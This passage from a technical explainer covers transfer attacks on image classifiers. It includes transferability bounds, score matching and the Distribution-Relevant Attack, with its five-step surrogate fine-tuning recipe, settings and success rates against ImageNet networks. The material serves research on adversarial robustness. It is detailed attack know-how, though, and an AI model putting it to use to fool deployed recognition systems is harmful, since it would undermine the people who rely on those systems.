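A small $\beta$ means that the gradient changes slowly, and $\beta = 0$ means that it doesn't change at all. Their measure of similarity, $S$, is the lowest gradient alignment between the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$ over all inputs and labels. Consider a targeted attack that succeeds on the surrogate with probability at least $q$, within a budget $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. The probability that both models then predict the target class is at least

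$$q - (e_F + e_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(2-q) + q\,c_F}{c_G + \varepsilon} - \frac{q\,\varepsilon}{c_G + \varepsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

Here $e_F$ and $e_G$ are the models' error rates on clean images. The square root is the distance between two arrows of length 1 whose cosine is $S$, so it is zero when the gradients always agree. The remaining two quantities compare the loss before and after the attack, with an allowance for curvature. If $x'$ is the adversarial example and $t$ the target class, they are

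$$c_F = \max_x \frac{\min_y \ell_F(x', y) - \ell_F(x, t) + \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x, t)\|_2}, \qquad c_G = \min_x \frac{\min_y \ell_G(x', y) - \ell_G(x, t) - \beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x, t)\|_2}$$

A larger $\beta$ raises $c_F$ and lowers $c_G$, and both changes weaken the lower bound on the transfer rate. Smoother models and more similar gradients therefore raise this bound.

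As a number, though, the floor is useless for ordinary networks. Take the best case, where the attack always works on the surrogate and neither model makes mistakes on clean images. The bound simplifies to

$$\frac{c_G - c_F - \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S}}{c_G + \varepsilon}$$

The surrogate's loss can't fall faster than its slope and curvature allow, so $c_F$ is never below $-\varepsilon$. In practice $c_G$ is at most zero, because on some images the target's post-attack loss for its own prediction will be below its original loss for class $t$. So the bound can be positive only if $\sqrt{2-2S} < 1$, which means $S > 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.141, and $S$, the minimum over all inputs, must be lower still. The bound is a guide to which properties matter, but it can't predict how often an attack will transfer.

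Yang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on transfer, which falls as the models become smoother or their gradients less alike. Smoothness therefore makes gradient alignment a better guide to transfer across the whole perturbation budget, whether alignment is high or low, but it does not always favour transfer. Without smoothness, two models' decision boundaries can lie close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. This may partly explain why Adam and colleagues' opposite gradients failed to prevent transfer.

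Yang and colleagues used the result for defence. They trained sets of networks that vote together, hoping that no single perturbation would fool them all. On MNIST, under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 0.0% for a set trained only for dissimilar gradients and 93.0% for a set trained for both dissimilarity and smoothness. However, the attacker had full access to the networks, and smoothness alone makes that kind of attack harder, so not all of the difference comes from reduced transfer.

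### Why improving one can harm the other

An attacker wants a surrogate that is both smooth and well aligned with the target, but training that improves one of these properties often reduces the other. Zhang and colleagues studied this trade-off using adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as clean images. Models trained on slightly perturbed images make better surrogates than ordinary ones, but this advantage disappears when the training perturbations are large.

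Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss at each image, averaged over images, and similarity by the average alignment. Small training perturbations made the surrogate much smoother and reduced alignment only slightly. Larger ones added little smoothness because the surrogate was already so smooth, while its alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. The researchers argue that the altered images move the surrogate's training data away from the target's, so the two models come to rely on different features.

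To check this, they changed the training data in other ways. One was label smoothing, which trains the model to give the true class slightly less than full probability. It made the surrogate smoother but lowered the average alignment between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. Even a mild version cut the untargeted transfer rate at a budget of 8/255 from 71.4% to 44.8%.

The shared-and-private example shows how this can happen. Suppose smoothing shortens a surrogate's private part from 3 to 1 and its shared part from 1 to 0.3. The gradient is now a third as long, but its alignment with an ordinary target has dropped from 0.10 to 0.09. Smoothing helps if it removes mostly the private part, and we can't determine which part it removed by measuring smoothness alone.

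Across many surrogates, Zhang and colleagues found that transfer rates correlated with alignment at between 0.585 and 0.924, depending on the target, dataset and budget, and with smoothness at between 0.410 and 0.774. Together the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates. On CIFAR-10, alignment mattered less and smoothness mattered more as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. For VGG-16, the correlation with alignment fell from 0.924 to 0.816, and the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.614 to 0.774. We would expect this if the gradient at the clean image becomes a poorer guide over longer distances. The surrogates were trained differently, so other effects of training may account for some of these correlations. Several methods for training surrogates try to improve both alignment and smoothness.

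### Does flatness guarantee transfer?

Even if a model isn't smooth overall, attackers can look for a region of input space where its loss is flat. An adversarial example lies in such a region if small changes to it hardly change the surrogate's loss. Many researchers came to believe that examples in flatter regions transfer better, partly by analogy with training, where models whose loss is flat around their trained weights often do better on new data. Researchers dispute how reliable that pattern is.

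A more direct argument for flatness treats the target's loss surface as the surrogate's surface shifted sideways by a small distance. After the shift, an adversarial example on a narrow peak would no longer be on the peak, but one on a wide plateau would still have a high loss. Flatness would guarantee transfer if every target were a shifted copy of the surrogate and the plateau were wider than the shift.

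Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), deny that it does. They study the difference between the target's loss and the surrogate's loss at the same input, $D(x) = \ell_G(x) - \ell_F(x)$. If $D$ is small at the adversarial example, an attack that works on the surrogate also works on the target. With $p_y$ for the surrogate's probability for the true class, their bound on the average squared difference is

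$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big] + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla \log p_y(x+\delta)\|^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2 \sum_i \big|\partial_i^2 \log p_y(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how the images are distributed. The first expectation measures how much the two models differ on clean images. The next is the steepness of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example, and the last is its curvature there. Fan and colleagues identify flatness with low steepness. They conclude that flatness isn't enough, because an example can have low steepness and high curvature.

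They illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. Its slope is zero at $x = 0$, where the size of its second derivative is 2, and at $x \approx 1.25$, where that size is about 6.3. At $x \approx 0.81$, the slope is about 1.3 but the second derivative is zero. The sum of the slope and the size of the second derivative is therefore lower there than at either of the flat points.

However, the proof doesn't support the role that Fan and colleagues give to curvature. It assumes that the second derivatives of $\log p_y$ are never positive. The curvature term in an intermediate step is therefore zero or negative, so leaving it out would give a valid and tighter bound. The proof instead replaces the term with its absolute value, which makes curvature appear to hurt transfer. A higher upper limit on the difference between two models also doesn't show that the difference itself is larger.

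Part of the disagreement is about what flatness means. Zheng and colleagues measured it by the worst result within a small distance of the adversarial example, which already accounts for curvature. By that measure, an example at the top of a sharp peak isn't flat, even though its slope is zero. Fan and colleagues' proposed attack penalises steepness at random points around the adversarial example, so it also searches for a flat region.

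Their conclusion is still right, but for a simpler reason. Flatness is a property of the surrogate alone, and the target may rely on different features. The surrogate's loss could be high across a wide, flat region where the target's loss stays low. The first expectation in Fan and colleagues' bound accounts for this through $\nabla D$, the difference between the two models' gradients. They expect this difference to be small because both models do well on clean images. But two models can both have a low loss on an image and still have nearly perpendicular gradients, as the alignment of 0.141 between two accurate networks suggests. Flatness protects an attack against small differences between models but does little about large ones, so seeking flat regions can improve transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

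### Where the shared part comes from

Two networks with different architectures and starting weights have no obvious reason to share any weaknesses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weaknesses come from the data. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

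$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Some features are useful but not robust. A faint texture might be common in photographs of cats and rare in photographs of dogs, yet so weak that a small perturbation can erase or add it. People don't notice such a texture, but a network trained only for accuracy is likely to use it because it helps distinguish cats from dogs. Other networks trained on similar images will tend to learn to use the same texture, and a perturbation that adds it to a photograph of a dog will push all of them towards "cat".

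Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by perturbing training images until a network assigned each one to a different class. They then relabelled each image with that class, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also help to predict the class of unaltered images.

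This would explain why adversarial examples transferred between the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST, since both halves contain the same patterns. It also offers another reason why heavy adversarial training makes a model a worse surrogate. The model learns to ignore non-robust features, while an ordinary target still uses them, so the two models' gradients become less similar.

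The experiment doesn't show how much of each perturbation consists of shared features. The low transfer rates of plain PGD suggest that the proportion is often small. A network can still learn a useful pattern from thousands of perturbations that each contain only a trace of it. If the shared part of the gradient reflects patterns in the data, an attacker might be able to enlarge that part by making the surrogate's gradients follow the data more closely, without knowing anything about the target model.

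## How does score matching become a regulariser for the surrogate?

Two networks trained for the same task can have very different gradients, even though the data distribution is the same for both. Zhu and colleagues therefore fine-tune a surrogate so that its input gradients follow the data distribution more closely. Two surrogates fine-tuned this way should have similar gradients and produce similar perturbations. In the shared-and-private example, fine-tuning should shorten the private part of the surrogate's gradient.

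The target is an ordinary network that the attacker can't fine-tune, so this only helps if the target's gradients already align with the data distribution to some extent. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conjectured that ordinary training unintentionally produces this alignment. That would explain why the input gradients of ordinary classifiers often highlight the parts of an image that people consider important.

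Zhu and colleagues also assume that different classifiers tend to agree on images that resemble their training data and to struggle with images that do not. An untargeted attack should therefore move an image away from the distribution of its own class, and a targeted attack should move it into the distribution of the target class. To do either, the attacker has to know which pixel changes make an image more or less typical of a class.

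### The score and Langevin sampling

A probability density $p(x)$ is high where images are common and low where they are rare. Its score is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the image:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The score has one entry per pixel value. It points in the direction in which the log density grows the most (Song and Ermon, 2019, *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*). In one dimension, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$ has log density $-x^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, so its score is $-x/v$. This score points towards the mean, and its magnitude is larger for points further out and for narrower distributions.

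Langevin sampling uses the score to turn an arbitrary starting point into a typical example. To sample an image of class $y$, take many small steps along the score of that class, adding random noise each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p(x_{t-1} \mid y) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\;\xi_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions, the result becomes an exact sample from $p(x \mid y)$ as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. Diffusion models, which generate images from noise, also use learned scores. *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a 2025 textbook, describes an early version that runs Langevin sampling at a series of decreasing noise levels.

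For a standard normal distribution, the score is $-x$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no noise, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, so every starting point shrinks towards 0, the peak of the density. With noise, the samples stay spread out and their variance settles at about 1.05, close to the true value of 1.

With the direction reversed and the noise left out, each step multiplies $x$ by 1.1, so a point that starts at 1 reaches 2.59 after ten steps. The density there is more than 17 times lower than at the start. Similarly, stepping against the score of an image's own class moves the image towards pictures that are rare in that class, which is what Zhu and colleagues want from an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, they want to step along the score of the target class.

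An attacker can't directly differentiate the density of photographs of frogs or corn, because nobody knows the formula for it. The attacker only has examples from each class.

### Matching an unknown score

*Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) introduced a way to fit a model's score to the data's score without knowing the data's score. The method was designed for a different problem, fitting a density known only up to a constant factor. Such a model has the form $p_\theta(x) = q_\theta(x)/Z_\theta$, where $q_\theta$ is easy to compute but $Z_\theta$ is an integral over all possible inputs, which is practically impossible to calculate in more than a few dimensions. Since $\log p_\theta(x) = \log q_\theta(x) - \log Z_\theta$ and $Z_\theta$ does not depend on $x$, it disappears from the gradient, so the model's score, $s_\theta(x) = \nabla_x \log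 q_\theta(x)$, is easy to compute.

Score matching chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average squared distance between the two scores:

$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|s_\theta(x) - s(x)\|^2\big]$$

The average is over the data distribution, and $s$ is the score of the data. Hyvärinen's definition also has a factor of ½, which doesn't affect which model fits best. Expanding the square gives

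$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|s_\theta(x)\|^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(x)^\top s(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|s(x)\|^2\big]$$

We can estimate the first term by averaging over training examples. The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so we can ignore it when choosing $\theta$. The middle term is the problem, because it depends on both $\theta$ and the unknown score.

In one dimension, the average in the middle term is $\int p\,s_\theta\,s\,dx$. The data's score is $s = (\log p)' = p'/p$, so multiplying it by $p$ leaves just $p'$. Integration by parts then gives

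$$\int p\,s_\theta\,s\,dx = \int p'\,s_\theta\,dx = \Big[p\,s_\theta\Big]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int p\,s_\theta'\,dx$$

The bracket is zero if $p\,s_\theta$ vanishes far from the data. The remaining term is $-\mathbb{E}[s_\theta'(x)]$, the average slope of the model's score with the sign reversed. Integration by parts has moved the derivative from the unknown density to the model, which we can differentiate. The unknown density now enters only through the average, which we can estimate from examples.

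With many pixel values, the same argument applies to each one separately, and the results add up. The sum of the slopes, $\sum_i \partial^2 \log p_\theta / \partial x_i^2$, is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. The distance becomes

$$D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

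We can check this on a case where both scores are known. Let the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. The scores are $-x$ and $-x/v$, and the average of $x^2$ is 1, so the true distance is $(1 - 1/v)^2$. The computable part is

$$\frac{1}{v^2} - \frac{2}{v} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{v}\Big)^2 - 1$$

This is the true distance minus 1 for every $v$. At $v = 2$, the true distance is 0.25 and the computable part is −0.75. The computable part reaches its minimum of −1 at $v = 1$, where the model matches the data. Because the constant is missing, we can't judge how good the fit is from the computable part alone, but we can still use it to compare models.

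Both terms are necessary because minimising the squared gradient, $1/v^2$, alone would make the model infinitely wide and flat, while minimising the trace term, $-2/v$, alone would shrink it to a narrow spike. Hyvärinen described the trace term as a kind of normalisation because it counteracts the tendency to give every input the same density. Together, the two terms favour models that place the data near peaks of the right width.

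The derivation requires the data to take continuous values and have a differentiable density. The average squared lengths of both scores must be finite, and the product $p\,s_\theta$ must vanish at infinity. Hyvärinen's proof that score matching recovers the true parameters also assumes that some setting of the model fits the data exactly. Song and Ermon add that the data must be spread over the whole input space for score matching to estimate the score reliably. If real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, their score is undefined. To avoid this, Song and Ermon add faint noise to the training images.

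### From a density to a classifier

A classifier doesn't give a density over images. It gives $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ for a given image. An attacker follows the gradient of its logarithm, which is the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. Zhu and colleagues match this gradient to the score of the images in class $y$. With $p_D$ for the data distribution, they define the distance

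$$\mathrm{DCG} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x \mid y)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The regulariser measures the distance between the gradients of the conditional density, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the ground-truth density, $p_D(x \mid y)$. In practice, its two averages become a single average over labelled training images.

The rest follows Hyvärinen's derivation, with $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ in place of the model's score. As Song, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Sliced Score Matching*, point out, the integration by parts doesn't require the fitted function to be the gradient of a log density. Zhu and colleagues assume that $p_D(x \mid y)$ approaches zero as $x$ moves infinitely far from the origin, and they take the boundary term to vanish. Dropping the constant leaves the gradient-matching loss:

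$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCG}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\Big[\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Since the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the expression in brackets equals $\|\nabla_x L\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2 L)$. It is low when the loss has a small slope at a training image and curves upwards around it, so minimising it favours a surrogate whose loss has a local minimum near each training image.

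The DCG involves the gradients of two different quantities, the probability that a given image shows a frog and the density of that image among photographs of frogs. Zhu and colleagues assume that it can be useful for the first gradient to follow the second.

Srinivas and Fleuret had already used score matching to regularise a classifier, but they matched a different gradient. They treated the logits $z_y(x)$ as a model of how common each image is, with joint density

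$$p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z_\theta}$$

Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the model's score for class $y$ is $\nabla_x z_y(x)$, the gradient of the logit. This score can be matched directly to the data's score because both are gradients of a log-density with respect to $x$.

The logit gradient isn't tied to the classifier's predictions, though. If we add the same function of $x$ to every logit, all the logit gradients change but the softmax probabilities stay the same. The gradient that Zhu and colleagues use is

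$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_x z_y - \sum_k p_\theta(k \mid x)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change this expression, so the gradient-matching loss acts on the class probabilities and on the gradient that PGD follows.

The trace also depends on whether we differentiate the logits or the log-probability. Many networks, including ResNet-50, use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The logits of a ReLU network are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, to get a nonzero Hessian. The log-probability has some curvature even with ReLU, because the softmax is curved.

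A case with two classes shows how the loss then behaves. Let $p$ be the probability of the true class and $d$ the difference between the two logit gradients. For linear logits, the gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)\,d$ and the trace of its Hessian is $-p(1-p)\|d\|^2$. At a single image, the loss is

$$(1-p)^2\|d\|^2 - 2p(1-p)\|d\|^2 = (1-p)(1-3p)\,\|d\|^2$$

The gradient-matching loss is zero when the network is certain of the right answer. For a fixed $d$, it is lowest at $p = 2/3$, so it favours less confident predictions than cross-entropy does. When $p$ is between 1/3 and 1, the loss is negative and falls without limit as $d$ grows.

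Srinivas and Fleuret had a similar problem with their version of the loss, as the trace fell towards minus infinity during training. They attributed this to the limited number of training images, since a model can lower the loss by placing an ever narrower peak at each one. To prevent this, they added a small penalty on the square of the trace. Zhu and colleagues' objective has no such penalty.

### Estimating the trace with a random vector

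The squared gradient takes little compute, but the trace takes much more because each entry on the Hessian's diagonal normally needs its own gradient computation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the diagonal has about 150,000 entries. Even for handwritten digits with only 784 pixels, Song and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took around seven hours when they trained a fairly large density-estimation network with exact score matching.

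Hutchinson's estimate avoids this cost by using a random vector $v$ whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. For any square matrix $A$,

$$v^\top A\,v = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,v_i v_j$$

On average, $v_i v_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $v^\top A\,v$ is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of $A$, which is its trace.

Take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

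Its trace is 5. If each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimate is 7 when the two signs agree and 3 when they differ, so it averages to 5.

The method computes the estimate without forming the full Hessian. It first computes the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the image and takes the inner product of that gradient with $v$. Differentiating the resulting scalar with respect to the image gives the Hessian multiplied by $v$, and a final inner product with $v$ gives the estimate. This takes two gradient computations regardless of the number of pixels, and the first also supplies the squared-gradient term.

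However, the estimates are noisy. With random signs, the variance of one estimate for a symmetric matrix is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, according to a result quoted in *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023). In the example, this is 4. If the entries of $v$ come from a normal distribution, *Hutch++* (2020) gives the variance as twice the sum of all the squared entries, which is 30 here. Zhu and colleagues' condition on $v$ allows either choice.

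They draw one vector for each image. A single estimate may be far from the true trace, but the errors have mean zero, so they tend to cancel over many images and training steps. More vectors would reduce the noise but take longer. Song and colleagues found that one was often enough.

Srinivas and Fleuret reduced the computation needed for the estimate further. They add a small amount of random noise to the image and measure how much the logit changes. Part of the change is due to the slope and part to the curvature. The noise is equally likely to point in either direction, so the slope part averages to zero and the average change gives an estimate of the trace. This needs one extra forward pass through the network and no extra gradient computation. But the slope part doesn't cancel in a single estimate, so the result can be noisier than Hutchinson's.

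### The Distribution-Relevant Attack

Zhu and colleagues call their method the Distribution-Relevant Attack, or DRA. It has two stages. The attacker first fine-tunes the surrogate and then runs an ordinary attack on it. The fine-tuning minimises

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCG}}$$

where $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradient-matching loss. The first term keeps the surrogate working as a classifier. The second is a regulariser, an extra term that steers training towards some solutions over others that may classify the training images equally well.

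Zhu and colleagues regularise the surrogate so that it has fewer quirks that the perturbation can overfit to. A standard regulariser would instead constrain the perturbation, since that is what overfits.

Each update of the surrogate has five steps:

1. Take a batch of 32 labelled training images and compute the cross-entropy loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the true label's log-probability with respect to each image, and square its length.
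3. Draw one random vector per image and use it to estimate the trace of the Hessian.
4. Add the squared length to twice the estimated trace, and average over the batch to obtain the gradient-matching loss.
5. Change the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the gradient-matching loss.

The last step differentiates a quantity that already contains second derivatives, so each update is much slower than in ordinary training. For ResNet-50, one epoch, or pass through the ImageNet training set, took eight hours on a single V100 graphics processor. Zhu and colleagues ran 20 epochs, which took 160 hours. The attacker has to do this training only once for each surrogate and can then use the surrogate to attack any number of images and target any class.

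The researchers set $\lambda = 6$ and used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, cut to 0.0001 at epoch 10. They took classifiers already trained on ImageNet from the PyTorch library and fine-tuned them on random crops of the same training images, so the surrogates had no additional data to learn from. They also tried other values of $\lambda$, including negative ones, which push the surrogate's gradients away from the data's score. Very large values may make it harder for the network to learn to classify.

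In *TransAudio*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same loss to speech recognition, explicitly as a regulariser to stop adversarial examples from overfitting the surrogate. Because speech recognition outputs a sequence of tokens instead of a single label, they computed the gradient-matching loss for each token, averaged the results and gave the average a weight of 0.01. They also needed Hutchinson's estimate because audio has so many samples per second, typically 16,000.

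After fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues normally run standard PGD on the new surrogate, with the same budget and numbers of steps as in their baseline tests. Because the attack is unchanged, an attacker can also combine the surrogate with momentum, random resizing or other improvements to PGD.

If the surrogate's gradients matched the data's scores, PGD's steps would resemble Langevin sampling, run backwards for an untargeted attack and forwards for a targeted one. But PGD adds no noise after its random start, uses only the signs of the gradient entries and keeps the perturbation within the budget. Zhu and colleagues assume that the image still moves out of one distribution or into another.

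They also assume that the match extends beyond the images used for fine-tuning. The gradient-matching loss compares gradients only at training images, and only for each image's own class. An attack moves the image away from real photographs as soon as it starts. A targeted attack relies on the match generalising further, because it follows the gradient of a class the image doesn't belong to. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the attack turns a photograph of a tree frog into "corn". It uses the surrogate's gradient for corn at a picture of a frog, but fine-tuning matched that gradient to the data only at pictures of corn.

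## How much does score matching raise transfer?

Before DRA, *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Sun and Li, 2022) described the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA), which tried to align a surrogate's gradients with the data by altering the network's structure.

### The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack

Zhu, Sun and Li got the idea for IAA from adding Gaussian noise to images, which changes each pixel value by a small random amount drawn from a normal distribution. For some images, this noise alone fooled several networks. Adversarial examples made from these images also transferred much better than others across different surrogates.

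The researchers hypothesised that these images lie where data density is low, so networks have not learned to classify them well. If so, an attack that pushes an ordinary image towards a low-density region should transfer.

A simpler explanation is that these images lie close to the decision boundaries of many networks, so almost any perturbation makes the networks misclassify them. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that adversarial examples transfer better when they start from images that are hard for the surrogate to classify. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in attacks that query the target, the images that resisted attack lay far from the boundaries. An image near a boundary need not be rare. For example, a typical photograph of one dog breed may lie close to the boundary with a similar breed. The noise experiment is therefore consistent with the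 low-density hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

IAA tries to move images in the direction that lowers their density fastest. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which applies IAA to networks that label every pixel, gives this direction as $-\nabla_x \log p(x, y)$, where $p(x, y)$ is the joint density of images and labels. Since

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$$

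and the last term does not depend on $x$, the gradient is the same class score that DRA uses. The two methods therefore have the same goal and differ in how they change the surrogate.

To know whether a change helps, the attacker has to measure how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with an unknown score. The integration by parts behind score matching makes this possible. Let $u(x)$ be the surrogate's gradient, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, scaled to length 1. If the boundary terms vanish,

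$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(x)^\top \nabla_x \log p(x, y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \frac{\partial u_i(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

The right-hand side requires only the network and examples of the data. It is large when the gradients around a training image point towards the image.

IAA makes two changes to an ordinary trained network. One replaces ReLU with softplus, which has a parameter $\beta$ that sets how sharply it bends:

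$$\text{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big), \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as $z$ passes zero. With $\beta = 10$, the slope of softplus rises only from 0.27 to 0.73 as $z$ goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With softplus, the surrogate's gradient therefore changes more gradually as the attack moves the image.

The other change reduces the influence of later layers. In a ResNet, each block adds the output of a residual module $F_l$ to its own input $h_l$, which reaches the next block unchanged through a skip connection. IAA gives some of the modules a smaller weight $\gamma_l$:

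$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \gamma_l F_l(h_l)$$

An ordinary ResNet has $\gamma_l = 1$ in every block. If three successive blocks have $\gamma_l = 0.5$, the part of the gradient that passes through all three modules shrinks to about an eighth, while the part that follows the skip connections keeps its full size. The balance between the two affects both the network's accuracy and its value as a surrogate, according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a study of attacks on radar-image recognition.

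Zhu, Sun and Li report that IAA improved transfer in every case they tested and outperformed the best existing attacks. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a different explanation for this improvement. It argues that IAA reduces interactions within a single-step perturbation, so the effect of changing one part of the image depends less on the changes elsewhere.

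### DRA in untargeted attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested DRA on 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images that all the surrogates classified correctly. For untargeted attacks, they ran ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. The attack was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the difference in transfer comes from the surrogate. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

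| Network tested | PGD | Best of five other attacks | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61.26% | 92.46% | 99.24% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.62% | 88.40% | 99.56% |
| DenseNet-201 | 53.56% | 85.24% | 99.28% |
| VGG-19 | 53.00% | 83.56% | 98.26% |
| SENet-154 | 24.78% | 64.20% | 93.92% |
| Inception-v4 | 21.96% | 51.05% | 92.66% |
| Inception-v3 | 20.86% | 54.60% | 95.56% |
| Inception-ResNet | 17.60% | 46.78% | 92.56% |
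| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 3.82% | 18.82% | 58.46% |

The five other attacks, which included momentum and random resizing, all used the original ResNet-50. DRA's advantage over them was small where they already transferred well and largest on the networks least like ResNet-50.

The results were similar with ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 as surrogates. Across the 32 pairings of a surrogate with a different convolutional network, PGD succeeded 17.60% to 83.06% of the time and DRA 91.00% to 99.86%. Against the vision transformer, PGD succeeded 3.82% to 6.54% of the time and DRA 52.08% to 58.46%. When Zhu and colleagues attacked three surrogates at once, the other methods improved, but DRA still transferred best.

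The paper's baselines are inconsistent. It reports PGD from DenseNet-121 in two tables, and for seven of the eight targets the second table gives a rate 3 to 9 points lower. Each difference is a whole number, so an editing error seems more likely than a second run of the attack. Even with the higher baselines, DRA's smallest gain from this surrogate is 27 points, so the inconsistency does not change the conclusion.

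Perturbation size is a more serious complication. If fine-tuning makes the signs of the gradient more consistent from step to step, more pixel values will end up at the cap, making the overall perturbation larger. Zhu and colleagues do not report overall sizes, but PGD starts from a random point with a root-mean-square change of about 9/255, and the maximum is 16/255, so DRA's perturbations could be up to about 1.7 times as large as PGD's.

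A similar increase in perturbation size raised transfer sharply in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment, so size may explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it. Momentum also makes perturbations larger, yet it fooled Inception-ResNet 25.26% of the time, compared with 17.60% for PGD and 92.56% for DRA.

Combining DRA with other attacks helped little because there was little room left to improve. Adding random resizing raised DRA's success on Inception-ResNet from 92.56% to 94.02%. Some combinations did worse than DRA with plain PGD. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding a method that favours gradients from skip connections cut success on Inception-ResNet from 92.24% to 70.22%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind alter the gradient so that it matches the data less closely.

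DRA also improved transfer on two other datasets. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 4/255, DRA fooled VGG-19 61.97% of the time, compared with about 43% for PGD. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs with the same classes as ImageNet, DRA fooled Inception-v3 99.24% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, compared with 59.47% for PGD. PGD's rate is nearly three times its rate on the main test images. If the ImageNet-V2 test included images that Inception-v3 already misclassified, those errors would count as successes for both attacks, so both rates may be inflated.

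### DRA in targeted attacks

Zhu and colleagues ran targeted attacks with the same 300 steps and ten target classes as their PGD baseline. Perturbations from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 made other networks predict the target class between 75.93% and 94.23% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the original ResNet-50.

The strongest rival was TTP, which trains a separate network for each target class to generate perturbations. This table compares the two methods with ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as surrogates:

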